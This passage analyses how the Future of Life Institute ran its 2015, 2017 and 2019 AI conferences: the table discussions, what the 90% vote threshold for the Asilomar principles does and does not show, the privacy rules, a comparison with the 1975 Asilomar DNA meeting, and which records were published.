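Scott Alexander's notes for Slate Star Codex give the fullest account of the discussions. He describes a lunch session at which each table was supposed to discuss the principles, perhaps reword them, and decide which ones to support. The official timetable puts lunch an hour before the breakouts, so some tables may have started early. He thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", such as that the benefits of AI should go to everybody. Watching "a bunch of geniuses" debate them reminded him of sensory deprivation experiments, in which people with nothing to see or hear begin to hallucinate.

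Alexander's table went well. The moderator, a Harvard professor, explained the moral idea behind each suggestion, encouraged reasonable debate, and led the group to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes at the project and others became very emotionally invested. According to his girlfriend, other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

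Even a principle that sounds like a platitude can hide a serious disagreement. Lin, for example, agreed that AI should benefit as many people as possible, but told Conn that this wording implied consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall results. Consequentialism might allow a government to harm a small group badly if everyone else gained enough. People who put rights first would want different wording, and a table with people on both sides could easily spend its ten minutes on this one principle.

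Lin thought the mixture of professions made the work harder. "This was a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity," he told Gizmodo. The Asilomar guests had to find words that meant roughly the same thing to a roboticist, an economist and a human rights lawyer. Lin also said there was a lot of talk about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values were. He thought technologists were understandably uncomfortable with that question.

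The contrast between the tables suggests that a good moderator mattered a lot. But a moderator skilled enough to lead a whole table to one answer might also have led it to a different answer. FLI's final survey reduced this problem, because guests could vote for a version that their table had rejected. FLI could also have given the same principle to two tables and checked whether they produced similar wording.

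### What 90% support means

Under the 90% rule, any group of just over a tenth of the voters could block a principle. If all 146 people whom FLI counted at the main conference voted, that meant 15 people. About 39 guests worked for companies or private laboratories, so about four in ten of them would have been enough. The eight lawyers, rights campaigners and arms-control campaigners were too few to block a principle on their own.

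A rule like this favours wording that no large group objects to. If 80% of guests support a principle that companies must let outsiders test their systems, and 95% support a principle that systems should be safe, only the second survives, although the first would change more. This probably explains some of the platitudes. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, defended the vagueness of the principle that research should aim at "beneficial intelligence". He told Gizmodo, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways", and said the important thing was that developers were thinking about benefit at all. That is a reasonable aim for a first attempt, but a vote for the principle doesn't show much agreement if the voters interpret it differently.

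Each principle can have 90% support without 90% of voters supporting the whole list. Suppose 100 people vote on ten principles, and a different ten people reject each one. Every principle gets exactly 90% support, but nobody supports the whole list because each voter has rejected one principle.

If each of the 23 principles had exactly 90% support among 100 voters, those voters would have cast 230 rejections in total. The number of people who supported every principle would depend on how those rejections were spread among the voters.

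| Who rejected the principles | Voters who support all 23 |
|---|---|
| The same ten people rejected every one | 90 |
| Rejections fell at random | About 9 |
| Everyone rejected two or three | 0 |

In all three cases the average voter supports 20.7 of the 23 principles, so the survey is good evidence that the guests agreed with most of the list. It is much weaker evidence of a shared vision, if that means one set of statements that nearly everyone accepted. Higher votes would strengthen that evidence. If each principle got 97% of 100 votes, there would be only 69 rejections, so at least 31 voters would have supported all 23. FLI's summary gives the threshold but not the vote for each principle.

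The summary also omits how many people voted. FLI writes that each principle had the support of at least 90% "of the conference participants", which taken literally means at least 132 of the 146. But if 100 people answered the survey and FLI calculated the 90% from their answers, a principle needed only 90 votes, or 62% of the participants. The people who were dismissive of the project were perhaps the least likely to answer, which would make agreement look higher than it was.

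The signatures don't settle this either, because guests could sign or decline regardless of how they had voted. Grebey, in *Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk Endorse 23 Principles for A.I*, quotes FLI's explanation that the list was "signed by those wishing to associate their name" with it. Most signatories hadn't attended the conference. Grebey counted 2,337 soon after publication, 16 times the number of guests.

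The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to decide how to resume gene-splicing research had voted differently. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the organisers stayed up on the last night to write a statement and handed it out in the morning. When one participant asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, the chairman, Paul Berg, preferred something less formal, though he allowed votes on some points. As the lunch bell rang, he asked for a show of hands on the whole statement, which had changed during the morning. Four or five of the roughly 150 scientists voted against it, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, and Stanley Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording.

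FLI's guests saw the exact wording of each principle, which is an advantage. But Berg's vote, though hasty, showed how many people opposed the statement as a whole. FLI could have learned how many opposed its principles as a whole by adding one question to its survey.

The secretariat of a later Asilomar meeting, held in April 2026 on AI in nuclear and biological security, claimed less expert support for its principles. It adopted them itself, based on discussions among more than 100 experts, according to *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026). Readers therefore can't tell from the list how many of those experts agree with it.

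### Two promises of discretion

For the 2015 meeting, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invoked the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. FLI interpreted the rule more strictly, to mean that nobody's talks or statements would be shared without their permission.

Suppose an executive admits over coffee that their company would skip safety tests if a rival got close. The usual rule would let another guest write that "an executive at the meeting" had said so, but FLI's version would require the guest to ask the executive's permission first, and the executive would probably refuse.

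In 2017 FLI called its rule the "FrieNDA". The name suggests a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) between friends, which relies on goodwill rather than legal enforcement. Under this rule, Conn posted recordings of talks only if the speaker approved. Alexander understood the policy as discouraging detailed accounts of who said what, so that people wouldn't worry about how others would report their words. He felt free to publish ten general impressions, including remarks by unnamed experts. For guests who wanted to write about the meeting, the FrieNDA was therefore closer to the real Chatham House Rule than FLI's 2015 version had been.

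Alexander was careful not to name the moderator he admired, a Harvard professor. But FLI had published biographies of the guests, and one of Alexander's readers soon used them to suggest who the professor was. This did no harm, since Alexander had only praised him, but calling him "a Harvard professor" would have protected him no better if a guest had quoted him saying something embarrassing.

### Reporters at the 1975 meeting

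In 1975, the organisers admitted 16 journalists on the condition that they file nothing until the conference ended. The organisers taped the sessions for an archive, and any speaker could ask them to stop the tape, though nobody did. When the scientists noticed the reporters' own microphones, they let the reporters record for their stories but not broadcast the tapes. A press conference followed the next day.

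The delay gave reporters time to learn the science, and Fredrickson calls their coverage generally laudatory and respectful. People still argued publicly for years about whether the research was safe.

The journalists' presence doesn't seem to have made the scientists polite. Michael Rogers of *Rolling Stone* reported that one of them, Ephraim Anderson, demanded a show of hands from a panel that had drafted safety rules, to see who had experience with organisms that could cause epidemics. The members sheepishly admitted that they had too little. When Watson called for an end to the moratorium he had helped to start, Maxine Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months. Historians can still read who opposed the restrictions and why.

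Critics outside the meeting also had a chance to reach its participants. Berg's committee had publicly proposed the conference in July 1974, and on the third day the participants received an open letter from the activist group Science for the People. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely without public participation. The conference did not formally discuss the letter, but the scientists had a copy before they voted.

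FLI had better reasons for privacy than Berg did. Many of its guests worked for competing companies. An employee who doubted their company's safety policy might say so in a private room but not in front of a reporter, even one who promised to publish nothing until Sunday. The guests also had reason to fear sensational headlines.

These reasons apply mainly to the small groups, where people needed to try out arguments and change their minds, and much less to the talks and panels, nearly all of which FLI later put online. Letting a few reporters into the audience under the 1975 conditions would have done little harm. Neither of FLI's rules prevented it from publishing the number of votes for each principle, since a total doesn't identify anyone.

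### What reached the public

FLI's approach to recordings was a good compromise because speakers could talk freely and decide afterwards whether to release the video, and most released it. For the 2015 meeting, FLI posted slides from 13 of the 17 talks but no video with the programme. It released more in 2017, as the table shows.

| Part of the 2017 meeting | What FLI published |
|---|---|
| Workshop talks | Slides for most |
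| Eight workshop panels | Nothing |
| 14 talks listed for the main conference | Video of 12, with slides for 8 |
| Eight main panels and the Kahneman conversation | Video of all |
| Seven hours of small groups, including the workshop's | No recordings or notes |
| Survey on the principles | The threshold and the final list |

The two missing talks are Shane Legg's on superintelligence and Heather Roff's from Sunday morning, though each speaker also appears in a panel video and Roff's workshop slides are online. Friday's unlisted talks by economists are a larger gap. Blue and Hogan write that all the talks are publicly available, which is nearly true, but they were criticising how the principles came about, and the talks contain little about that. The eight panel videos cover AI in general, and nobody outside FLI can find out which sentences the guests rejected.

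Interviews show some of the disagreement. *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), lists 15 interviews, 12 of them with people who had attended the conference. Lin and Dan Weld both criticised principles they had signed. However, FLI introduced the first nine interviewees as researchers who had signed the list, so the interviews were a poor way to find guests who had refused to sign. FLI's rules for readers' comments excluded rude or repetitive posts and links to personal blogs. Alexander's account on his own blog drew 480 comments.

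Professional reporters depended on what FLI and the guests chose to give them. Metz, writing for *Wired* soon afterwards, called it a private conference and wrote that "the enormity of the subject deserves some privacy". He worked from the first videos and from guests willing to talk, and concentrated on the economic session. The economist Andrew McAfee, one of those guests, told him that several stars of AI research had approached him after his talk to say he was underestimating how fast the technology would change. McAfee didn't name them, and the cameras in the main hall couldn't have recorded such conversations, so readers have only his word for what was said and can't ask the researchers what they meant.

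In June 2018 Metz wrote about the meeting again, describing the superintelligence panel in a *New York Times* story about Elon Musk's quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg. Gizmodo and Grebey covered the principles and mentioned contentious discussions and fierce debates, but did not report who had argued for what. The press reports give a fair idea of the subjects and the mood. Alexander's few paragraphs are still more informative than the press reports about the discussions at the tables, although he saw only one table himself.

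### Beneficial AGI 2019

FLI kept the basic format when it returned to Puerto Rico in 2019. CSER, which sent several researchers, describes a two-day technical workshop followed by two and a half days for a broader group (CSER, 2019). The programme in *Beneficial AGI 2019* (Gronlund, 2019) included speakers from Tencent, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which made it less Western than Asilomar's. The FrieNDA still applied, and FLI again posted talks only with the speaker's approval and released no video of the workshop.

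The small groups changed most. At the main conference, the hours after lunch became "optional breakouts & free time", much as they had been on the beach in 2015, and FLI moved the organised group work to the workshop. On the workshop's first morning, groups worked on an assigned task for 75 minutes, then had an hour to report and debate one another's answers. They could continue after dinner. The next afternoon, a panel discussed what all the groups had agreed on and which controversies were worth clarifying. Asilomar's timetable had included nothing like this.

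In 2019 FLI also used its survey of participants to find the questions that divided them most, and gave each one a panel, whereas in 2017 it had kept only the statements that nearly everyone supported. Five consecutive panels discussed whether to build superintelligence at all, what should happen to humans, who or what should be in control, whether people would prefer AGI to be conscious, and what goal civilisation should strive for. Most lasted 20 minutes. The first had four panellists and a moderator, so each person had about four minutes to speak.

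On the last morning, after 45 minutes of group discussion about the conference itself, everyone voted electronically to rank a list of actions. In the 2017 Asilomar survey, a guest could support both planning for catastrophic risks and sharing AI's profits without deciding which mattered more. Ranking shows where guests would spend limited time and money first.

Gronlund's page links to videos of 13 of the conference's 14 panels and debates, including all five on the survey's most divisive questions. It doesn't give the survey's figures or the result of the final vote.
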